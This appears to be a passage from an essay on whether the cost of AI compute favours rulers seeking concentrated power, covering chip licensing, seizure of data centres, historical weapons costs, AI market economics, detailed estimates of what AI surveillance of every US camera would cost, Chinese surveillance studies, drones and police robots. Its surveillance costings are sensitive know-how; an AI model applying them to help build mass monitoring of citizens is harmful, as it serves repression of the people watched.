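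Sastry and colleagues discuss how suppliers could keep a hold over chips after selling them. Each chip could contain a digital licence that a regulator had to renew, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence expired. The ruler would then depend on the regulator's continued approval. But hackers might learn to disable the chips, and whoever issued the licences would gain power over every user. A more speculative proposal is to require several parties to approve the largest uses of compute, just as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. That would make it harder for one person to misuse the chips, although each party could block uses that most people wanted.

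### Seizure and alliance

A government may take what a supplier refuses to sell. About three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so an American president who ignored the law could use his own police to seize most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so he could also take over machines that were doing other work instead of waiting for new chips. The ruler of a country that rents its compute from abroad has much less to seize.

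The Supreme Court has stopped such a seizure before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled in June that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them to their owners. The ruling protected the owners because Truman obeyed it, and a president whose machines would enforce his orders regardless of any ruling might not obey.

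A ruler who seized a data centre would not gain the factories that make its chips. Invading Taiwan might give him TSMC's factories, but they need parts and maintenance from abroad, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. Foreign suppliers are therefore the most secure source of opposition to him, though they could take years to have an effect.

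Suppliers may also prefer to help a ruler. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC would lose little by refusing one small customer while others were waiting, but it could not easily refuse the American companies that buy most of these chips. A ruler can also offer suppliers tax exemptions, quick permits or protection from competitors. Giving favours on that scale to every soldier in an army would cost him far more.

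Foreign governments could ask for more than a company would, because they can block exports for political reasons. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Both countries are absolute monarchies. The companies had to meet strict security and reporting rules. The announced conditions protected American technology and did not require either monarchy to give its subjects a say in government.

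## The case that high costs favour the few who can pay

The two Gulf companies that won permission to buy Nvidia's best chips also had the money to buy them. Most governments could not afford such a purchase, and almost no opposition movement could. On the third position, high costs favour the strong because they stop weak actors and leave strong ones with fewer rivals. The argument predates AI and was first made about weapons.

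### Orwell's rule about weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell complained that the newspapers had neglected the most urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it was to make. He argued that an age will tend towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Craftsmen could make a musket almost anywhere, which Orwell thought had made the American and French revolutions possible.

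Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build the atomic bomb. Orwell therefore expected two or three huge states to divide the world. He thought they would be unable to conquer one another, and that nobody inside them would be able to revolt. He also thought that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have caused a return to barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state.

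Later events fit Orwell's rule better for states than for the people in them. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, which is more than he expected but still very few. However, the number of democracies rose in the decades when the United States and the Soviet Union kept the most expensive arsenals in history. In Algeria and Vietnam, fighters with cheap weapons outlasted much richer opponents. A nuclear weapon is also useless against a crowd in the ruler's own capital. The cost of the weapon that decides wars between states may therefore be a poor guide to what a ruler can do at home.

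### Cannon and castles

Historians have made a similar argument about artillery. Before cannon, a noble in a stone castle could defy his king for months, while the king had to keep paying the army outside. *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (Bean, 1973) treats cannon as a central reason larger states replaced smaller ones. *Europe's Big Bang* (Quillette, 2021) gives the popular version, in which only monarchs could afford large arsenals of cannon, so power passed from the nobles to the state.

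Early cannon don't fit this account, because they were cheap and weak. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, by the historian Clifford Rogers, reports that a small gun cost 13 shillings and 4 pence in 1353, a fifth of the price of a springald (a large mounted crossbow). For almost a century, guns knocked down houses inside a town but did little damage to its walls. The English had many large guns at Rouen in 1418, but they still had to starve the city out, which took nearly six months.

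Between about 1400 and 1430, gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from roughly the width of the ball to three times its width. The gas then pushed for longer, so the ball hit walls much harder. Harfleur held out for more than three months in 1440 but for only seventeen days in 1449. A contemporary English list includes a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450, several of which had previously withstood long sieges.

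Improvements made in the same years cut the price of cannon, which gunsmiths set by weight, by about a third. The large expense was buying enough heavy guns and paying for the gunners, powder and labourers to use them. Cannon therefore favoured whoever was rich, and the richest person was not always the king. In the 1430s the duke of Burgundy, a great noble who had fought against the king of France, had artillery that could demolish most fortifications.

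From about 1500, engineers built fortresses with low, thick walls and angled bastions, which cannon could not easily break. These fortresses were also very expensive. Geoffrey Parker, in *The Military Revolution* (1988), describes how the republic of Siena began an ambitious programme of them in 1553 but ran out of money before finishing. It had little left for an army and surrendered to its enemies in 1555. But some Dutch towns with modern defences held off the armies of Philip II, who was far richer than they were.

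Some historians doubt that the weapons came before effective government. *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* argues that technological determinism, the view that technology decides how societies develop, gives too little weight to what a society needs before it can adopt a weapon. A king had to collect taxes before he could buy heavy guns, so effective government may have been a cause of his artillery as well as a result. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* adds that the rising cost of war strengthened royal power but left governments constantly short of money.

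Gennaioli and Voth (2012), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain why the rising cost of war strengthened some states and ruined others. Europe had hundreds of small states in 1500 and only a handful of powerful ones by 1800. In their model, the effect of war depends on how much it costs and how divided a country was to begin with. Once winning wars depends on money, the ruler of a united country gains by building a tax system. The ruler of a divided country would face too much local resistance for the effort to be worthwhile, so the high cost of war leaves him even further behind.

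### Who has to agree to pay

Cheap weapons sometimes brought political rights. Rogers notes that in England a man with an income of 40 shillings a year from land had to own a bow, and that the same income gave him a vote in parliamentary elections. The guilds of Flanders gained political power after their foot soldiers defeated French knights at Courtrai in 1302. But these rights spread slowly and unevenly. Infantry had broken the dominance of knights by about 1500, yet kings ruled most of Europe for the next three centuries.

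*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Orwell's about expensive weapons. It argues that great powers' weapons now cost so much that only governments with wide popular support can afford enough of them. The British record supports this, since Parliament's consent helped the government raise more money than its rivals could. Both claims can be true, because expensive weapons are beyond the reach of rebels but also make the government depend on the people who pay for them.

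The essay suggests that this dependence may be ending. If automated factories could mass-produce smart weapons, a state's strength might no longer depend on its popularity, and it could ignore protests more easily. Cheap weapons would then help the ruler, contrary to Orwell's rule, because an autonomous drone, unlike a musket, may not need a willing person to fire it.

Several readers objected in comments on the essay. One argued that no practical number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone. Another thought the future would depend on whether the decisive weapon was a cheap drone flown by a young engineer or an AI model that cost billions of dollars. The essay contains no measurements that would settle either point.

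### Why AI favours large producers

AI has an economic feature that cannon lacked. A second cannon cost nearly as much as the first, but once a company has trained a model, it can make another copy for almost nothing. Economists call a cost that stays the same however much a company sells a fixed cost, and the extra cost of producing one more unit the marginal cost. For an AI company, training is mostly a fixed cost and inference a marginal one. The average cost of a unit is:

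Average cost = training cost ÷ units sold + running cost per unit.

In a hypothetical market, two companies sell equally good models and charge by the unit, which is a million tokens. Each unit costs either company $1 to process and sells for $2. The large company sells 8 billion units a year and the small one 1 billion. Each has to train a new model every year to keep its customers.

| | Large company | Small company |
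|---|---|---|
| Average cost if training costs $2 billion | $1.25 | $3.00 |
| Yearly profit | $6 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| Average cost if training costs $6 billion | $1.75 | $7.00 |
| Yearly profit | $2 billion | Loss of $5 billion |

When training becomes more expensive, each company is $4 billion a year worse off. The large one can afford this, but the small one has to find investors who will cover much bigger losses. If it gives up, its customers can only buy from the large company, which could then sell all 9 billion units at $3 each and make a profit of $12 billion a year, twice what it made before the cost went up.

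Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find this kind of cost structure in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading AI systems had roughly tripled each year for about fifteen years. They add that one model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so its maker can spread the cost of training over many industries. In their view, rising costs push the market towards natural monopoly, a situation in which one company can serve all the customers more cheaply than several could. Growth in demand pushes the other way:

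Number of equal companies a market can support = total units sold × (price − running cost) ÷ training cost.

In the example, customers buy 9 billion units at a margin of $1 each. If training a model costs $2 billion, four companies with equal sales could each cover it, but if it costs $6 billion, only one company could. If total sales also tripled, four could again each cover the cost. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

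Korinek and Vipra also compare foundation models with earlier digital platforms, where years of fierce competition ended with a few dominant companies. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT, which makes a monopoly less likely. However, a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, an advantage that platforms did not have, and this makes a monopoly more likely. Unless further progress becomes much harder, the leader could then keep extending its lead. They warn that whoever controls AI that can do any cognitive work would probably gain power far beyond the economy.

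### Large organisations may become easier to run

In big organisations, the people at the top have usually known too little about what was happening below, which limited the advantages of size. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will switch to another brand, but this may no longer be true by the time she has explained it to a ministry.

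*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI makes it easier for a headquarters to use local knowledge in two ways. AI can turn that knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, for example by learning from sales records or recordings of skilled workers. It can also process far more of that data than a human manager could. In the paper's model of a headquarters and several local managers, people work harder when they have more to gain from owning the assets. Local ownership therefore motivates the managers, but central ownership lets headquarters coordinate them.

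Once headquarters can obtain the local knowledge, central ownership is certain to produce more value if:

Gain from coordination > (N ÷ K) × (1 + A × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)).

N is the number of local units, and K is the number of units whose information headquarters can handle. A measures how much of the value of extra effort a manager could still get without headquarters. The gain from coordination is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the units together.

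Suppose a chain has 11 shops whose managers could obtain half the value on their own, so that A is 0.5. If headquarters can handle information from only two shops, coordination has to make effort 8.8 times more valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 11, 1.6 times is enough. A much smaller gain then justifies taking decisions away from the managers, even though they are no worse at their jobs.

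Ordinary computers have already concentrated control in some businesses. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the market share of the four largest American retailers grew from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They link growing concentration to information technology but accept that past trends may not predict what advanced AI will do. The retail figures also reflect other changes, such as the spread of large out-of-town stores.

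Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. People may remain better at reading a face or handling rare cases with little data. Even if AI made every decision, signals take time to travel, so a drone in combat may have to act without waiting for instructions. No contract can cover every event, so separate AI systems might need authority to deal with surprises. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may simply prefer a human judge. They expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves.

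Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model concerns owners who want to produce as much value as possible. A ruler may want control even when it makes the country poorer, and many rulers have accepted that loss. But poor information used to make central control harder as a country grew. If AI removed that difficulty, a large state could still spread its training costs over more people while keeping track of what they were doing. They think the political danger depends more on whether the people at the centre have to answer to anyone than on centralisation itself.

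### Competition among the leading laboratories

The market has not yet become a monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later, fourteen companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than eighteen months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of inference. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within seventeen months of its founding.

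The lead was still changing hands in 2026. On 7 September, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on its index, with 53 points each. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead with 58.

The lead in AI has passed between companies, which is good evidence that high costs have not given one company control. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that high costs favour the few who can pay, because the companies that have held the lead are all among the few that can spend billions of dollars. Korinek and Vipra saw xAI's rise as a sign that a newcomer could enter the market if it was willing to spend enough, but xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was already one of the richest people in the world.

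Competition also constrains the head of an AI company more than a head of state. It stops any one company from becoming the only source of advanced AI and dictating terms to everyone else, but it gives a government more suppliers to choose from, as the Pentagon found when Anthropic refused its terms.

### What free models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Someone else has already paid for the training, so a newcomer pays only to run the model. If free models stay nearly as capable as the best closed ones, the cost of training does much less to exclude weaker actors.

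Open-weight models have so far stayed fairly close to the best models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. That score was about 7 points behind the leaders of early September and 12 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Points do not convert neatly into months, and one new release can suddenly widen the gap. These scores also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company may have a better model that it uses only internally, and it would need that kind of advantage to pull away from its rivals.

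The supply of free models depends on companies choosing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta published its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising, and partly because its first model was too far behind the leaders to attract attention otherwise. A company might stop publishing its models if its interests changed. If training costs kept rising, fewer companies could afford to give their models away.

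Even if everyone had a free copy of the best model, they would not be equally powerful, because they would still have to pay for the compute to run it. Sastry and colleagues estimated that one copy of a large model might need a few dozen chips. If it needs 32 and each chip rents for $2 an hour, running one copy for a year costs about $560,000. A newspaper or a trade union might be able to afford that. A government that spent $5.6 billion could run 10,000 copies for a year.

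Free model weights reduce inequality most when the quality of an answer matters, and least when the amount of work decides the result. An opposition group might need only one copy of a model to check whether a new law is constitutional, and ten thousand copies would not give the government a much better answer. But a government that wants to read everyone's messages has to pay for each message, and so would an opposition that tried to protect everyone.

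Publishing a model's weights for free also removes a restraint on rulers. Anthropic and Microsoft could withdraw services because they controlled access to them, but a developer can't recall a model that a ruler has already copied. Publishing weights thus makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also helps many governments act without any AI company's consent.

### When a cost restrains the leader

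Suppose a ruler has 100 million crowns a year to spend and three rivals have 30, 20 and 10 million. All four want a system that gives its owner an advantage over anyone without one.

| Yearly cost of the system | Who can afford it alone |
|---|---|
| 5 million crowns | The ruler and all three rivals |
| 15 million | The ruler and two rivals |
| 25 million | The ruler and one rival |
| 50 million | Only the ruler |
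| 120 million | Nobody |

As the system's cost rises from 5 to 50 million crowns, the ruler has less money left but a much stronger position. The cost stops him only when it passes 100 million. An opponent who raises the cost, for instance by taxing chips, could therefore accidentally help the ruler if it ends up between 30 and 100 million.

By pooling their money, the rivals would have 60 million crowns and could buy a system that costs 50 million, provided that they trust one another to share it. Several middle-sized countries could likewise pool their money to train a model. If the system cost 70 million, the rivals could not afford it even together, and the ruler would have no competitor.

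A higher cost also strengthens taxpayers who can refuse to pay, as it strengthened the English Parliament under William III. But if a ruler completely controls the source of his money, the higher cost only keeps his rivals out.

Rivals may not need to buy the same system. A state that can afford a battleship gains little from it if a cheap mine can sink the ship. Free encryption software lets a person send messages that a government would find extremely expensive or impossible to decode in transit. The government then bears most of the cost of the contest, although it can still seize the phone and read the messages on it.

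## What automated surveillance and force would cost

East Germany needed at least one person in 80 to watch its population. AI could do much of that work, and anyone can estimate the cost from the prices AI companies publish.

### Every camera in America

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimated the cost of having AI monitor every surveillance camera in the United States. He wrote the essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He assumed that there are 100 million cameras and that a model processes one frame from each every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame. Good open-source models that can read images cost about 10 cents per million input tokens.

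Yearly cost = cameras × frames per camera × tokens per frame × price per token.

Each camera supplies about 3.15 million frames a year, so the cameras together supply about 315 trillion frames, or 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing them costs $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. That is about $93 per American, and about 30% of the $106 billion that the United States spent on intelligence in fiscal year 2024.

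His number of cameras is plausible. Employees of OpenAI and Google told a court in Anthropic's case that the country had about 70 million in 2018, according to the post *I want the deal that the US government got*. The other assumptions are choices, and some of them change the bill far more than the number of cameras does:

| Change to Patel's assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
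| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| One frame a minute | $5.3 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| A model that costs $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |
| 1% of frames also go to a model that costs $5 per million | $47 billion |
| 10% of frames also go to that model | $189 billion |
| The model sees only the 5% of frames in which something has moved | $1.6 billion |

One frame every ten seconds is enough to show that a crowd has gathered, but a model could miss one person handing another an envelope. Detecting the exchange would require more frames or a better model, and either could multiply the bill by ten. Many cameras can already detect movement, so a government could avoid most of the cost by analysing only the frames in which something happens, and not hours of footage of empty car parks.

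Patel counts only the tokens that go into the model. If the model also wrote a 50-token note about each frame, the notes would add $6.3 billion at 40 cents per million tokens.

Text costs much less to process than images. If every American produced 20,000 tokens a day (roughly 15,000 words) in messages, emails and transcribed phone calls, the same cheap model could read all of it for about $250 million a year, less than 1% of what Patel's cameras would cost. A model priced at $5 per million tokens could do so for about $12 billion. The government would still have to obtain the messages, and encryption would prevent it from reading many of them.

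Governments also hold records that nobody has time to read. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If each report is 5,000 tokens long, the $5 model could read a year's worth for $100,000.

### Whether anyone could supply the tokens

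Patel's system would use 864 trillion tokens a day, and the list price for a small customer does not show that a government could buy that many. China as a whole used just over 500 trillion a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion a month across all its products in May. Patel's system would need about eight times that. By March, only OpenAI, Google and ByteDance had passed 100 trillion a day, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026).

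The companies have little computing capacity to spare. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more than it could provide. Its services for developers then handled 22 billion tokens a minute. By October they handled nearly 32 billion, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Patel's cameras would send 600 billion a minute. If Google's volume kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach that level in about two years, and the cameras would then leave no capacity for other customers.

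Token counts are only a rough guide to capacity, however. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* says that they reflect computing effort more than practical use. The computation per token also varies, since a small model that describes car parks needs far less than a large one that writes software.

Patel's system would process 10 billion tokens a second. A fairly small model might use 10 billion weights on each token, which takes about 20 billion calculations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and if each chip achieved 40% of that in practice, the system would need about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, so processing the footage from every camera in the United States would take around 3% of the world's supply.

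Renting 500,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $8.8 billion a year, less than a third of Patel's figure. A government that ran its own model could therefore pay much less than the list price, if it could get the chips. A large state could build that capacity over a year or two. China is already building sites to produce tokens in bulk, and the first in Beijing can supply 1.4 trillion a day, with a target of 10 trillion, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026). Patel's system would need about 600 sites of the present size, or 86 of the planned size.

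A small, rich state would need far fewer chips. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people and would need about 16,000 H100s if it had as many cameras per person as the United States. Its state-backed AI company may buy 35,000 faster chips from Nvidia, which would be enough, although nothing in the American announcement suggests that the company wants them for surveillance.

### How quickly the price might fall

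Patel expects the cost to fall quickly, because he assumes AI of a given ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. Monitoring the same cameras would then cost $3 billion in the second year and $300 million in the third. By 2030, he writes, watching the whole country might cost the government less than remodelling the White House.

Published measurements suggest that tenfold is possible but not certain. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used a larger set of prices and found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year. To estimate how much came from better algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, where competition leaves little profit for price cuts to remove, and took out the effect of cheaper hardware.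 This left an improvement of about 3 times a year.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $315 million | $3 million |
| 5 times | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 3 times | $3.5 billion | $390 million |

The $3 million figure is hard to believe. A million tokens would have to cost a thousandth of a cent, whereas renting H100s to process them costs nearly 3 cents today. Chips and software together would have to become about 2,800 times more efficient in four years. The price of understanding a street scene may also fall more slowly, because the tests that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues used consist mostly of written questions, and developers train their models to do well on such tests. But even if the price fell only threefold a year, the bill in 2030 would be tiny for a large government.

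The average price of using a Chinese model almost doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, from 6.8 to 13.46 yuan on a common billing basis, according to a state research academy cited in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). Usage still went up. The price increase seems to contradict all of the above, but the academy averaged the models on sale, and those of 2026 can do more than those of 2025. Customers who write software will pay for the better model, while a government that wants notes on camera footage can keep using the old one. Still, the Chinese figures show that strong demand can hold prices up, and a buyer as large as Patel's imaginary government would add a great deal of demand.

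The price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of a job. A newer model may cost less per token but more per answer if it reasons at length before answering, because it uses more tokens. This hardly affects the cost of a system that processes each video frame once, but it matters for one that has to decide whether two people who met in a park are planning a strike.

Patel also thinks falling prices mean that, by 2028, the government could use an open-source model for surveillance even if the three leading American companies all refused to help. He expects that model to be behind the best ones but easily able to take notes on a camera feed.

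### What the estimate leaves out

The United States already has the cameras, but most belong to shops, households and companies, and many only store footage on site, so someone would have to connect them. A country without cameras would have to buy them first. At $500 each, including installation, 100 million cameras would cost $50 billion, which is more than it would cost to run Patel's AI for a year.

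The law may also keep the government from using the footage. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant for a phone company's records of a customer's movements. Patel's claim that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a third party, such as a bank or phone company, is therefore too strong. Agencies still buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. A ruler who ignored the courts would avoid these legal limits but would still have to connect the cameras.

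False alarms would cost more than either. In 2017 South Wales Police scanned faces in the crowds around the Champions League final in Cardiff, and 2,297 of the system's 2,470 watchlist matches were wrong. Facial recognition has improved a lot since then, but Patel's cameras would supply 864 billion frames a day, and a model that wrongly flagged just one in 100,000 would raise 8.6 million false alarms a day. Spending five minutes checking each one would take 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, which is about the number of full-time staff the Stasi had. At $30 an hour, that would cost $7.9 billion a year.

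AI could take over most of this work too. If a stronger model used 20,000 tokens to check each alarm, at $5 per million tokens, checking them all would cost about $315 million a year. The model would also make mistakes, and a democratic government would have to answer for those in court. A dictator might mind false alarms much less. If he arrests some innocent people, others may become more careful in front of cameras, although they may also conclude that obedience will not protect them.

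Someone still has to act on what the checking finds. If 1% of FinCEN's 4 million reports deserved an investigation and each took an investigator two weeks, the work would occupy about 1,800 people. At $150,000 each, they would cost nearly $270 million a year, 2,700 times the cost of having the reports read. AI could do a lot of an investigator's paperwork, but it cannot yet search a house. Cheap surveillance therefore lets a government identify many more people it could arrest, but does not increase the number of police available to make the arrests.

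### What China spent when surveillance improved

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu used Chinese records to study what county governments did when digital surveillance gave them more information about their citizens. The counties introduced these systems, which were earlier and simpler than AI surveillance, under a national police programme called the Golden Shield. Xu's theory is that a dictator who does not know who his opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance by paying for public services. Once he can identify the most determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

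Counties adopted the systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had just adopted one with changes over the same years in counties that had not. After adoption, local governments arrested more political activists, spent more on public security and provided fewer public goods. Better information had made each police officer more useful, so governments paid for more policing.

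The central government did not choose the counties at random, and some may have adopted the system because they already planned to be stricter. Part of the extra security spending may also have paid for the system itself. But the fall in public goods is harder to explain in these ways, and it is a direct loss to citizens. They had benefited because the government did not know who opposed it, and they had not needed to bargain for anything.

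*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. To test whether it reduced protests, the study used the weather, which police can't influence, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. In places that had bought more facial recognition, good weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere.

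The method accounts for the fact that police buy cameras where they expect trouble. It cannot fully separate the effect of the cameras from that of the police's other actions, and news reports may miss protests that a well-equipped government has also censored. Still, it is the best available evidence that automated surveillance reduces protest rather than just recording it. Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. Part of the police spending therefore helped build an industry, which could make the next system cheaper for the police and for governments abroad.

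Neither study suggests that surveillance reduced the total cost of control. The Chinese government built its most intensive surveillance system in Xinjiang, where it also detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. The researcher Adrian Zenz calculated from official budgets that the region's spending on domestic security almost doubled in 2017, to 58 billion yuan, or about $350 per resident. That is nearly four times what Patel's system would cost per American. The region also advertised around 100,000 security jobs in about a year. Police used the cameras to identify people to stop, and the government hired staff to make the stops, run the checkpoints and guard the camps.

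### Drones, robots and their crews

Killing by machine has become cheap. In Ukraine, a small drone that carries explosives and sends its pilot live video costs about $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the defence institute RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their target, often because of jamming. Including the failures, each drone that reaches its target therefore costs $1,250 to $2,500. A ruler who used such drones against demonstrators at home would probably lose fewer, because demonstrators seldom have jammers.

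These prices don't include the people needed to operate the drones. A pilot usually flies one drone at a time, with colleagues who arm it and look for targets. Larger aircraft need many more people. In 2011 the US Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including those who maintained it and analysed its video. Software now guides some drones on the final approach to their targets, and one person may soon be able to direct many drones at once. But no army appears to have published what a large drone force costs with crews, repairs and losses included, so the savings are hard to judge.

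Machines are much worse at most police work than they are at killing people. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged robot Spot in 2020 for $74,500. It can climb stairs and carry a camera into a building, but it cannot handcuff someone who resists. In 2023 New York's police leased a wheeled security robot to patrol the Times Square subway station for about $9 an hour, which was less than the minimum wage. Officers had to accompany the robot, which added to their work, and the city withdrew it after a few months.

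In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman by sending a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives towards him. They had no robot that could have arrested him. A ruler with today's machines could likewise massacre a crowd much more easily than he could disperse it and detain its leaders. But a massacre could turn people and soldiers against him, so he may still prefer to send the police.

No police force is known to use robots that can make arrests, and nobody can quote a price for them. Forethought cites an estimate of $18 an hour for a humanoid robot, which gives a rough idea of what they might cost. At that rate, 100,000 robots working day and night would cost $15.8 billion a year, and at $1 an hour they would cost $0.9 billion. Both figures assume that a robot built for factory work could also guard a prison, and that nobody damages it.

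### Which actors could pay

The United States and China could already afford Patel's system. It would strain their supply of chips more than their budgets, and either could avoid most of the strain by watching fewer cameras or skipping empty frames. A poor country might not be able to afford it. If the average income is $1,000 a year and the government collects 12% of it in taxes, the system's cost of $93 per person would take more than three-quarters of the revenue. Such a government would probably watch only the capital, as many poor governments have done with human informers. It could still afford to read messages, which would cost about 73 cents per person even at American volumes. If prices fell fivefold each year, watching the cameras would cost less than 73 cents per person within four years.

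An AI company such as OpenAI has the compute for this surveillance, but it has no right to the country's camera footage and no police to act on it. OpenAI plans to spend more on compute in 2026 than Patel estimates the surveillance would cost.

A small group planning a coup would want to know what a few hundred officers, judges and officials were saying to one another, rather than watch the whole country. If it had access to the messages of 1,000 such people, at 50,000 tokens a day each, reading them for a year with the cheap model would cost less than $2,000. Using the $5 model would cost about $91,000, which is less than many of those officials earn in a year.

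## Which workers a ruler would still need, and whether AI would obey

Plotters who could read officers' messages cheaply would still need people to make arrests. AI does much more of the work in offices than in prisons or power stations. The people still needed can refuse orders, so a ruler's freedom to act depends on who those people are as well as how many there are.

### Office staff

AI does more unaided in offices than anywhere else. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records and analyse data by using ordinary software. OpenAI says the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work,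 at less than a third of the cost.

Suppose a government office handles 1,000 applications a day. If each takes a clerk half an hour, the office needs about 63 clerks. If AI gets 73% of the applications right, and a clerk takes five minutes to check each result and half an hour to redo each failure, the office needs about 27. If AI gets 95% right, it needs about 14, ten of whom only check results. The clerks who check every decision would be the last to go, and they are the most likely to notice that the office is turning down one party's supporters, but a ruler who doesn't mind mistakes could dismiss them too.

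AI's ability to do longer tasks is harder to judge. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon for GPT-4, released in 2023, was about three and a half minutes. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, most of which involve software. Success half the time is also a low standard for a government. If a project required four such tasks in a row, the model would finish it about one time in sixteen, unless somebody caught its mistakes along the way.

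AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". But *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These companies sell the models and employ people who are unusually good at using them, so a tax office would probably automate more slowly.

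### Surveillance analysts

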